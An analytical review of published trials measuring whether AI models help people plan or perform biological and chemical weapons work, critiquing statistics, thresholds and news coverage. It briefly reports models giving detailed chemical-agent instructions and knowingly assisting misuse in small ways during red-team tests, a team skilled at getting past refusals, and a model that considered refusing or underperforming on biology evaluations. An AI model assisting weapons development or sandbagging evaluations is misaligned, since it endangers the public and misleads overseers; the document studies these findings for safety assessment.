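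Anthropic reports a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, both measured against the same internet-only group, which averaged 25 percent. If the few people in that group were unlucky or unusually weak, both figures are too high. If they had averaged 30 percent, the uplift would have been about 2.1-fold for Opus 4 and 1.4-fold for Sonnet 4. The comparison between the two models would hardly change, but the evidence that either one helps more than a search engine would be weaker.

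A reader can detect circular reporting by noting, for each document, which model the researchers tested, when they tested it, how many people took part, and who did the grading. Documents that match on all four points count as one piece of evidence. A single trial can still be good evidence, and it is no weaker for being reported several times.

### The sabotage report and its headlines

In February 2026 several news outlets reported that Claude had helped to develop chemical weapons. Their source was a sentence in Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic had found that when Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a simulated computer in tests, they were too willing to assist with misuse, including "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development".

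The sentence didn't really belong in the report, which is about what a model might do on its own initiative. Anthropic explicitly excludes cases where people's harmful intentions are central. It had copied the sentence from the system card for Opus 4.6 as part of a long list of findings. The report's overall rating, "very low but not negligible", applies to sabotage by the model and not to chemical weapons.

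The card describes a small set of pilot tests that Anthropic ran separately from its main set of about 2,400 investigations. Another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one case, it got Opus 4.6 to write detailed instructions for making a chemical agent, but nobody was developing a weapon.

| Where | What readers were told | What it left out or changed |
|---|---|---|
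| System card, detailed section | One case of detailed instructions, in a small pilot with an AI playing the user | No check of whether the instructions would work |
| Sabotage report | Knowing support "in small ways" | The size of the pilot, the simulated user and the detail of the instructions |
| Axios | Models show "some vulnerability" to use in heinous crimes | The word "very" in "very low" |
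| NDTV | "The AI assisted in chemical weapon development" | "In small ways", and the fact that it was a test |

Axios was fairly careful, but it said the assessment covered what models do largely without "nefarious input from humans", which could lead readers to think that Claude had started work on a weapon unprompted. The table's last line comes from the summary above NDTV's article, *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The article itself quotes the full sentence, with its qualification, so anyone who kept reading could have corrected the impression. Upstox, a financial site, also kept "in small ways", but introduced the findings by saying that the model had shown capabilities unprecedented among Anthropic's earlier systems. That was wrong for this behaviour, because Opus 4.5 had done much the same in the pilot.

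The headlines made the finding sound like a real event, but Anthropic's summary is also partly to blame. It uses "in small ways" to describe detailed instructions, which is surprising and makes the finding sound milder. Journalists who had only the sabotage report couldn't have known what the phrase referred to.

The pilot measured whether the model would comply with a request it should refuse. It could not measure uplift, because it had no human participants and no baseline. A model that complies might give instructions that are wrong or that anyone could find in a library, while a model that refuses every request might still contain enough information to be very dangerous. The finding is a good reason for Anthropic to improve its safeguards, but it should not change estimates of uplift much.

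In the same card, Anthropic reports that rare conversations gave "significant uplift" on explosives and illegal drugs. These were also automated tests with no comparison group, so "detailed answers" would have been more accurate.

### Evidence that nobody has published

The largest gap is in evidence about chemical weapons. Companies usually write "chemical and biological" as if it were one subject, but most of their tests are about biology. The caption of Anthropic's February table refers to chemical and biological weapons capabilities, yet all five kinds of evidence in the table come from biology. Meta's report has a chapter on both but concentrates on biological agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats chemistry separately, using a public multiple-choice test, but acknowledges that a high score would not by itself show an ability to make chemical weapons. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic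 may have relied on only three chemical specialists.

Anthropic prioritizes biological over chemical risks in its testing because a pathogen can spread by itself, whereas a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. This is a sensible reason to spend more of a limited testing budget on biology, but it is not evidence about how much a model helps with chemistry. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also covers chemical weapons, and Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon after its biological attempts had failed.

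Public work on AI and chemical weapons does not address how much AI helps people develop them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, held a conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, and its scientific advisers have since formed a working group on the subject. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that software for drug discovery could propose thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They made none of the molecules and did not compare people with and without the software, so their paper supports a claim about what a program can generate but does not measure uplift.

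No one has published a laboratory trial that compares experienced scientists with and without an AI model. Experts are expensive and busy, and a realistic task for them would be closer to dangerous work than a beginner's exercise is. The evidence on experienced scientists, who might benefit soonest, therefore consists of written plans, specialists' opinions and test scores.

Evidence on open-weight models is also thin, even though their developers can't withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards. The Beam trial used an open-weight model as its baseline and found that Beam added nothing important. The trial did not show how much the open-weight model itself helps compared with the internet alone.

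Governments may hold results that they can't release. Anthropic offers a version of Claude on US networks classified Secret and Top Secret, where it doesn't require its usual biological filters, so officials could run tests that no company could describe in public. Outsiders don't know whether officials have run such tests or what they found. The silence is weak evidence either way, because a government would probably say nothing about an alarming result and might not bother to announce an unremarkable one. If an official hints that classified tests settle the question, an outsider should grade the claim 6 (truth cannot be judged) until someone with access and no stake in the answer has confirmed it.

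## Red-team studies that grade written plans

Intelligence agencies and AI companies use the term "red team" differently. In intelligence, a red team is a group of analysts who try to reason as an adversary would, given that adversary's aims, resources and beliefs. Its purpose is to correct the habit of assuming that other people work as we would. In AI testing, a red team tries to get harmful help from a model. Its members may know nothing about any real adversary, and often they aren't asked to imitate one.

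When a company reports that red-teamers found little uplift, it is describing what some biologists got from a chatbot in two days. A reader used to intelligence work may mistake this for a judgement about what terrorists could do.

In most of the studies below, specialists grade plans or laboratory protocols that people wrote with or without a model. If participants were randomly assigned and those with the model score clearly higher, the model probably improved the documents. The scores don't show whether the writers understood what they had written, could carry it out, or would notice when it went wrong.

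### RAND's fifteen teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) came closer than most to combining the two meanings. They divided 45 researchers into 15 teams of three, each playing a hostile group planning an attack. The main experiment used 12 of these teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

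Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, discussed their disagreements and then scored them again. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. No plan in the main experiment was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

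Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the abilities of the models they tested, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The team scores they published give a 95 percent confidence interval for the models' effect of about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. They acknowledge that they could have detected only a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams.

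Refusals make the result even harder to interpret. One model declined to answer many detailed questions, and most teams using it went back to searching the internet. The researchers also read the chat logs and found nothing that gave a team a meaningful advantage, which is useful extra evidence. But they didn't test any model without safeguards, so the logs can't show what these two models would have said if they had answered every question.

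The baseline consisted of only four internet-only teams, so each made up a quarter of it. One team spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario and scored lowest of the four.

The three extra teams had unusual backgrounds, and all of them had access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest. The third was skilled at getting past refusals and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Its score is weak evidence that a determined user could get much more from a model, because the team started late and only four specialists marked its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. An equal reduction would bring its score to about 4.7, below the 5.11 of the best team in the main experiment. The study also attributes the team's score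 mainly to careful reading of published papers rather than to the model.

### OpenAI's study and the disputed correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared the same month and describes a larger trial. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students each completed five written tasks in a session of up to five hours. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively.

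None of these differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's test. The company compared people with and without the model on every measure, for every task, in both groups. With that many comparisons, a few will usually look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so if OpenAI counted them all, a result would have needed a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI adds in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been significant.

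The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited this footnote in February 2024 when he argued that the study was far more worrying than OpenAI had suggested. The Bonferroni correction is strict here because people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others, so the 50 comparisons are not 50 independent chances of a false positive. OpenAI itself wrote that in a safety test, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

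But the correction is meant to guard against choosing an outcome, such as total accuracy, after seeing the results. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which test only for improvement and so make it easier to call an improvement significant. The dispute probably wouldn't have arisen if the company had named total accuracy as its main outcome before the trial. GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little, but a significance test can't show whether a gain of 0.88 matters. Only a score of 10 meant someone had completed the task. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as concerning, but said it didn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

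In this study, the larger gain for experts than for students (0.88 compared with 0.25) could come from expertise, from the safeguards or from both. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. About 10 percent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. The gap was smaller in a second count that included technical errors.

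### How uncertain is 2.53?

By mid-2025, Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 had found a 2.53-fold uplift, a very different result from RAND's. Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's finding, arguing that models had become substantially better since 2023. Models had improved, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards, gave people two days instead of RAND's seven weeks, and used a different marking scheme, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from better models.

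The figure of 2.53 is very uncertain. Anthropic gave the two averages as 25 and 63 percent, each "± 13%", and didn't say what the 13 points measured. Suppose they are the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average, and that each group had ten people. The standard error of each average is then 13/√10, or about 4 points, so the true internet-only average could plausibly be 8 points higher or lower than 25, between 17 and 33 percent. Even if the other group's 63 percent were exactly right, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.9-fold (63/33) to 3.7-fold (63/17).

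That is the favourable reading. If the 13 points are already the margin of error for the average, the internet-only figure could be between 12 and 38, and the uplift between 1.7-fold and 5.3-fold. That range includes Anthropic's 2.8-fold threshold and the fivefold threshold above which the company expected significant additional risk.

No model could have reached the fivefold threshold in this trial, because the internet-only group scored 25 percent, so a perfect score would be only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic did not rely on that threshold when it strengthened the model's safeguards.

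### A threshold that moved

For later models, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence and asked them to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The marking scheme listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, ten people had the model and eleven had only the internet. Anthropic registered in advance that an important signal would be either uplift of more than twofold or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures among people with the model. The trial found 1.97-fold uplift and an average of 5.8 failures. Announcing the test beforehand was good practice, and an analyst following Directive 203 would recognise it as an indicator. But the uplift fell just short of the threshold. People with the model scored 0.668 on average, which implies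 about 0.339 for the internet-only group. If that group had averaged half a percentage point less, the uplift would have been twofold.

The length of a trial also affects the ratio. An earlier trial with Opus 4 lasted two days, and the one with Opus 4.5 lasted four. Anthropic says the extra time raised the internet-only group's average, so it calculated each model's uplift against that model's own comparison group. This is fair, but it means a company could lower a model's measured uplift by giving everyone more time, if the extra time helps people without the model more than people with it.

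In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview. The twelve people who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. None produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two failures. Anthropic now said it would consider a result notable only if the average fell below 1.8.

By November's standard, 4.3 would have been an important signal. Anthropic says it set the new threshold because the protocol is already known and published, but its account of the trial doesn't mention the old threshold. The change probably made little difference to the safeguards, because Anthropic was already going to apply strong ones to this model. But someone who saw only the April card would think the model had fallen well short of notable performance, when it had met the standard Anthropic registered five months earlier.

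It met that standard only narrowly. Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 group's average as 5.8 failures in November and 5.6 in April, without explaining the difference, which is as large as the gap between 4.3 and 4.5.

The card gives the average scores only in a chart, without printed values. They appear to be about 0.64 for people with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for people with only the internet. But *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 as the lowest control score. The chart includes internet-only groups from both this trial and the earlier one, which may explain the mismatch. The uplift is about 1.7-fold with a baseline of 0.37 and about 2.4-fold with 0.27, so whether it exceeds November's twofold threshold depends on which baseline is correct.

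People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than people using the older Opus 4.5 did. The newer model may have been worse at this task, its users may have done worse because they had three days instead of four, or the difference may be due to chance, since the groups were small.

### Whose work are the graders marking?

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times by itself, with software tools. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model, so there is no sign that the biologists added anything on average. They may have improved some parts of what the model wrote and made other parts worse, or mostly copied it.

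If the model is responsible for most of a plan's quality, a high grade is weak evidence of what the participant learned. This matters more for an attacker who will have to adapt the instructions when something fails than for one who only needs good written instructions. Researchers could test what participants learned by taking the model away at the end of a trial and asking them to explain their plan or correct a mistake planted in it.

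Models also write at length, and graders may reward that. OpenAI suspected this had affected its own completeness results, since people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find. Conversely, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor on one automated test partly because its answers were shorter and left out small steps that earned marks. The company did not think the model had become less capable.

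| Trial | With the model | Without | Graders | Blind? | What would have counted as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, two models | 8 teams | 4 teams | Eight specialists | Not stated | A statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 people | 50 people | Gryphon Scientific | Yes | A significant difference in average scores, or in how many people scored 8 or more |
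| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8–10 people | 8–10 people | Deloitte | Not stated | Uplift above 2.8-fold |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 11 people | Not named | Not stated | Uplift above twofold, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 people | 6 people | Not named | Not stated | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures |

Only OpenAI says that its graders didn't know which answers came from people who had access to a model. A grader who does know may expect those plans to be better and mark them higher. Even blind graders might recognise a chatbot's style, so rewriting every plan in the same format before marking would help.

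The graders are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote OpenAI's tasks and graded the answers. It also helped design the RAND study, supplied 18 of its 45 participants, and had links to two of its eight graders. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024, then graded Anthropic's Opus 4 trial and designed the one for Opus 4.5. The field has few qualified people and this overlap isn't improper, but any mistake the graders share could affect several of the studies.

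### When there is nobody to compare with

Some exercises that companies call uplift trials have no comparison group. In a second test of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with PhDs used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and several outside experts judged how good each plan was and how much the model had contributed. They found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Since all the biologists had the model, the experts had to guess what the biologists would have written without it.

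In the same round, more than a dozen specialists questioned the model themselves and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic's rule was to count the ratings as evidence of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, chose 4. But these specialists were rating a tool they had just used. Several found that the model helped most in the areas they knew least, and one warned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own subject.

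Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5 relied on several small exercises. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a heavy user of language models, planned biological attacks. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also ran a chemical trial, which is welcome because such trials are rare. Seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic says the model gave "significant uplift" over the comparison group but doesn't report the scores. With only three people in that group, one weak chemist could account for much of the difference.

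In the test that Anthropic considered the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability, six teams each designed a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Outside experts ranked two of the generalist teams highest. Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

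That may be true, but if specialist knowledge made no difference, the top two of six teams would both be generalists one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). If it gave a small advantage, the same result would be less likely but hardly surprising. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. The experts estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without the model. That is striking even if it is out by a factor of three, but it is a guess, because no team did the work without the model.

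### Volunteers and adversaries

None of these participants closely resembles someone who wants to kill people. OpenAI recruited only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. RAND's teams were researchers who, according to Mouton and colleagues, may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers. A real group might have months instead of days, and could test part of a plan and try again if it failed. It would also have to avoid the police, keep its members' loyalty and pay for everything.

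These differences could make a model either more or less helpful. More time would help people without a model as well as people with one, and secrecy might make a private chatbot either more attractive or more frightening to use. An intelligence red team would begin with such questions. It might ask whether a particular kind of group would trust a chatbot at all, and the answer could matter more than a difference of a few points in the plans' scores.

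Refusals are a smaller problem than they were in 2024 because Anthropic now uses model versions without safeguards in its trials, but they haven't disappeared. Anthropic noticed that the version of Mythos 5 it used considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of the biology tasks, though it doubted that this had affected its conclusions.

### Are plans the only safe thing to grade?

Researchers who run these trials can reply that a written plan is the closest ethical substitute for asking volunteers to make a weapon. Someone who can't write a workable plan presumably can't carry one out, so poor plans are at least some reassurance.

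This is a good defence of running the trials, but it means accepting large limits on what they show. OpenAI says that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat. It found dangerous information easier to get online than it had expected, yet such attacks have historically been rare, so it inferred that the main obstacles probably lie elsewhere. If so, these trials don't measure uplift on the obstacles that matter most. Mouton and colleagues borrow a comparison from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

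Poor plans are also less reassuring than the defence implies. Anthropic acknowledges that its critical-failure thresholds are conservative, since even one such failure would probably ruin a protocol. That reasoning assumes people follow the protocol to the end without noticing the error, but someone with a laboratory and several months might find and fix it, perhaps with the model's help.

Having people write plans still carries some risk. OpenAI limited its trial to 100 people partly because every repetition would teach more people about biological threats. It also gave each of the five tasks a different subject, so that no participant's answers would add up to a method for making one weapon. That was responsible, but it meant the trial didn't test whether anyone could produce a complete plan. Studies can instead grade plans for something difficult and beneficial, as in the crop exercise,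 or real laboratory work on harmless materials.

Secrecy also makes the grades harder to check, because a company can't publish the plans for outsiders to grade again. But it could give the same anonymous plans to a second panel of vetted specialists, chosen by someone else, and publish how closely the two panels' grades match. This would cost far less than a new trial and wouldn't expose any more volunteers to dangerous material.

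## Laboratory trials and the meaning of a null result

Laboratory trials are better evidence than graded plans of whether someone could carry out the work, because participants have to produce something that either works or doesn't. In the largest published trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI models completed all three main tasks, compared with 5 of 76 novices who had only the internet. This is a null result, meaning that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

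A gap that isn't significant is one that chance could easily have produced. The true effect may be zero, or it may be real but too small for the trial to detect. Many people read "no significant difference" as "AI made no difference", which is a stronger claim. Getting five heads in ten tosses doesn't show that a coin is fair, because a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time would give five heads or fewer more than a third of the time.

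### How Active Site ran the trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone and received goals but no instructions for reaching them.

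All five tasks were common in molecular biology. The three "core" tasks represented stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine their results into something dangerous.

An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups at random. The model group had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The internet group's computers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The trial therefore measured what AI as a whole added to the internet, not what a new model added to the free ones most people already have. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

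Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who took no part in the judging mixed samples from both groups before handing them over.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They registered a detailed statistical plan later, before they knew who was in which group. After the trial ended, they lowered the passing mark for one core task because participants hadn't received enough material to reach the original mark. They also replaced their planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers. They still didn't know who was in which group when they made these changes, so they couldn't have chosen them to favour either group.

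The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say they consulted funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. A funder would have had little chance to influence the main result anyway, because the researchers registered the outcomes in advance and the judges didn't know which group they were judging.

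### Four successes against five

The success rates were 5.2 percent with models and 6.6 percent without, so people with models succeeded about four-fifths as often (a risk ratio of 0.79). But one more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal, and three more would have made that group's rate nearly 40 percent higher than the other's. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

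The successes also seem to have come from a small number of able people. Nine people completed all three core tasks. Only about four would have done so if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, even allowing for the rule that participants had to pass one core task before starting another. The result therefore depends partly on which group those nine happened to be assigned to.

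A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true effect. Here the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

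When they planned the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would succeed, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio is inside the interval, so the main result doesn't rule out relative uplift as large as the researchers expected.

The trial rules out the absolute uplift its designers expected, about 22 percentage points, because the interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. Four successes among 77 people are also hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13 percent. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that similar novices, with mid-2025 models and eight weeks, would rarely have completed the core tasks, but weak evidence about whether the models improved their small chance of doing so.

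### Why the trial could easily have missed an effect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. The planners calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group for their target of 90 percent power. They recruited enough people, but far fewer of them succeeded than the calculation assumed.

Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, and a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 2 here would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. If models had helped that much, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

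With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed at least 13 for a statistically significant result, but a true success rate of 12 percent would have produced only nine or ten on average.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

The main outcome is one of several that Hong and colleagues report.

| Analysis | Result with models, compared with internet only | When the researchers chose it |
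|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Before the trial |
| Completing each task | Higher on four of five, none significantly; the widest gap was 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059) | Before unblinding |
| The task with the widest gap, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025) | Before unblinding, as a supporting analysis |
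| Time taken to complete that task | About six days less | Before unblinding, as an exploratory analysis |
| Progress through intermediate steps | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | Exploratory; the plan had one milestone per task |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | 1.42-fold (0.74 to 2.62) | After the results |
| Pooled estimate for the three core tasks | 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35) | After the results |

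The last column matters because some results may look significant by luck, as with OpenAI's 50 comparisons. With four independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19 percent. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for this, arguing that each task involves a different skill. The result among regular attenders would not have been significant under the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used, applied to four tests.

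Another weakness of that result is that people knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending, so those who stayed may have differed between the groups in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented. Sixty-four people stayed in each group, which is mildly reassuring.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17, presumably from a different count of the steps.

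The pooled estimates are more informative because they combine all five tasks and allow for differences in ability between people. Their ranges are credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. The analysis gives about an 86 percent chance that models help with a typical task of this kind. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.

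Hong and colleagues use that limit to argue that large effects are unlikely, which is fair for a single task. The limit doesn't apply to what models could contribute to a whole project, because small gains at many stages can multiply.

The paper's section headings could support two very different news stories. A journalist could base "AI fails to help novices in virus experiment" on the heading "LLM access did not significantly increase success", or "AI speeds novices through virus experiment" on a later heading, "LLM access accelerates progress through experimental protocols". Both stories would overstate the evidence, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that none exists, and the finding of faster progress was only exploratory.

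The data permit a duller sentence:

A trial in summer 2025 detected no difference in how many novices completed three core laboratory tasks with and without AI models. However, the trial would probably have missed even a near-doubling of the success rate.

An analyst following Directive 203 could add that the models likely (55 to 80 percent) gave novices some help completing the core tasks, since the pooled analysis puts that probability at 78 percent. The analyst would have to say in a separate sentence that confidence is low, because only nine people completed the tasks and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

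### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller laboratory trial appears to show a much larger effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to do a routine three-day procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's model o1, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After those who had failed made a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

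The first gap, three against one, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the model had no effect. With groups this small, even four successes against one wouldn't be statistically significant. In each group, one person who finished failed the final check on whether the procedure had worked, which leaves three successes against two. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the trial may understate how hard the task is for people working alone.

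Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say that it lacked the power for a significance test. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed records of where people make mistakes and how a model helps or misleads them, and write that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

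Ten participants can supply plenty of useful, detailed records. But an AI company with a capability threshold eventually has to decide whether a model has crossed it, which requires some idea of how large the effect is. Variation between people is also a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, as Active Site did.

### Newer models and no new trial

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. When the trial began, the best models available to participants included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. All of these models are now several generations old. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and later models, and Anthropic has judged that its Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds.

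The best direct evidence of what has changed comes from the trial's own records. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations and notebooks. It found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written questions much worse than the 2026 models do. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. However, the analysis did not test whether the newer models' better advice leads to better laboratory work.

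Current models had mixed results on two recent benchmarks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that GPT-6 Astra interpreted raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41 percent of the criteria.

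A trial with today's models would probably find more uplift than the 2025 trial did, but nobody knows how much more. Someone who cites the 2025 result as evidence that AI doesn't help novices is relying on a test of models that hardly anyone would now choose.

### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks and the uplift those medians imply.

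| Group | Internet only | With models | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3-fold |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2-fold |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3-fold |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8-fold |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Yet the virologists' median forecasts imply the smallest relative uplift, which is close to the later pooled estimates. They mainly overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

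The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that superforecasters understand biology experiments better than biologists do. For the model group's success rate, for instance, the comparison of superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave a p-value of 0.24. Parry and colleagues resampled their data and got the same ranking in more than three-quarters of the samples, which is suggestive, but they rightly decline to draw a firm conclusion from one trial. A group that habitually gives low estimates would have done well on this question whatever its reasons.

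The result is still relevant to how companies use specialists. Anthropic relies heavily on specialists' opinions when it judges whether a model meets CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, and researchers can rarely check such opinions against an outcome. Here they could, and the people with the most relevant scientific knowledge were the least accurate at predicting how novices would perform. That is a reason to test the judgement of Anthropic's specialists on questions that a trial can answer. It doesn't show that they are wrong, because they are judging how useful a model is to an expert team, which is a different task.

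### From 0.3 to 0.2 percent

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell by one-third, to 0.2 percent. This may look like stubbornness, since the model group's success rate was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had predicted.

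A modest change is reasonable because the question covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and some deliberate releases would be the work of states or trained scientists. Suppose a forecaster attributes a third of the 0.3 percent to novices using AI. Even if the trial persuaded her that novices pose no risk, her estimate would fall only to 0.2 percent. The question is also about 2028, and a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about models that nobody has built yet.

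The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question fit this explanation fairly well. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25 percent of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of people without them. Given this fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7 percent, a little over twice the original figure. Forecasters evidently thought that novices' laboratory skill matters, but that much of the risk depends on other things.

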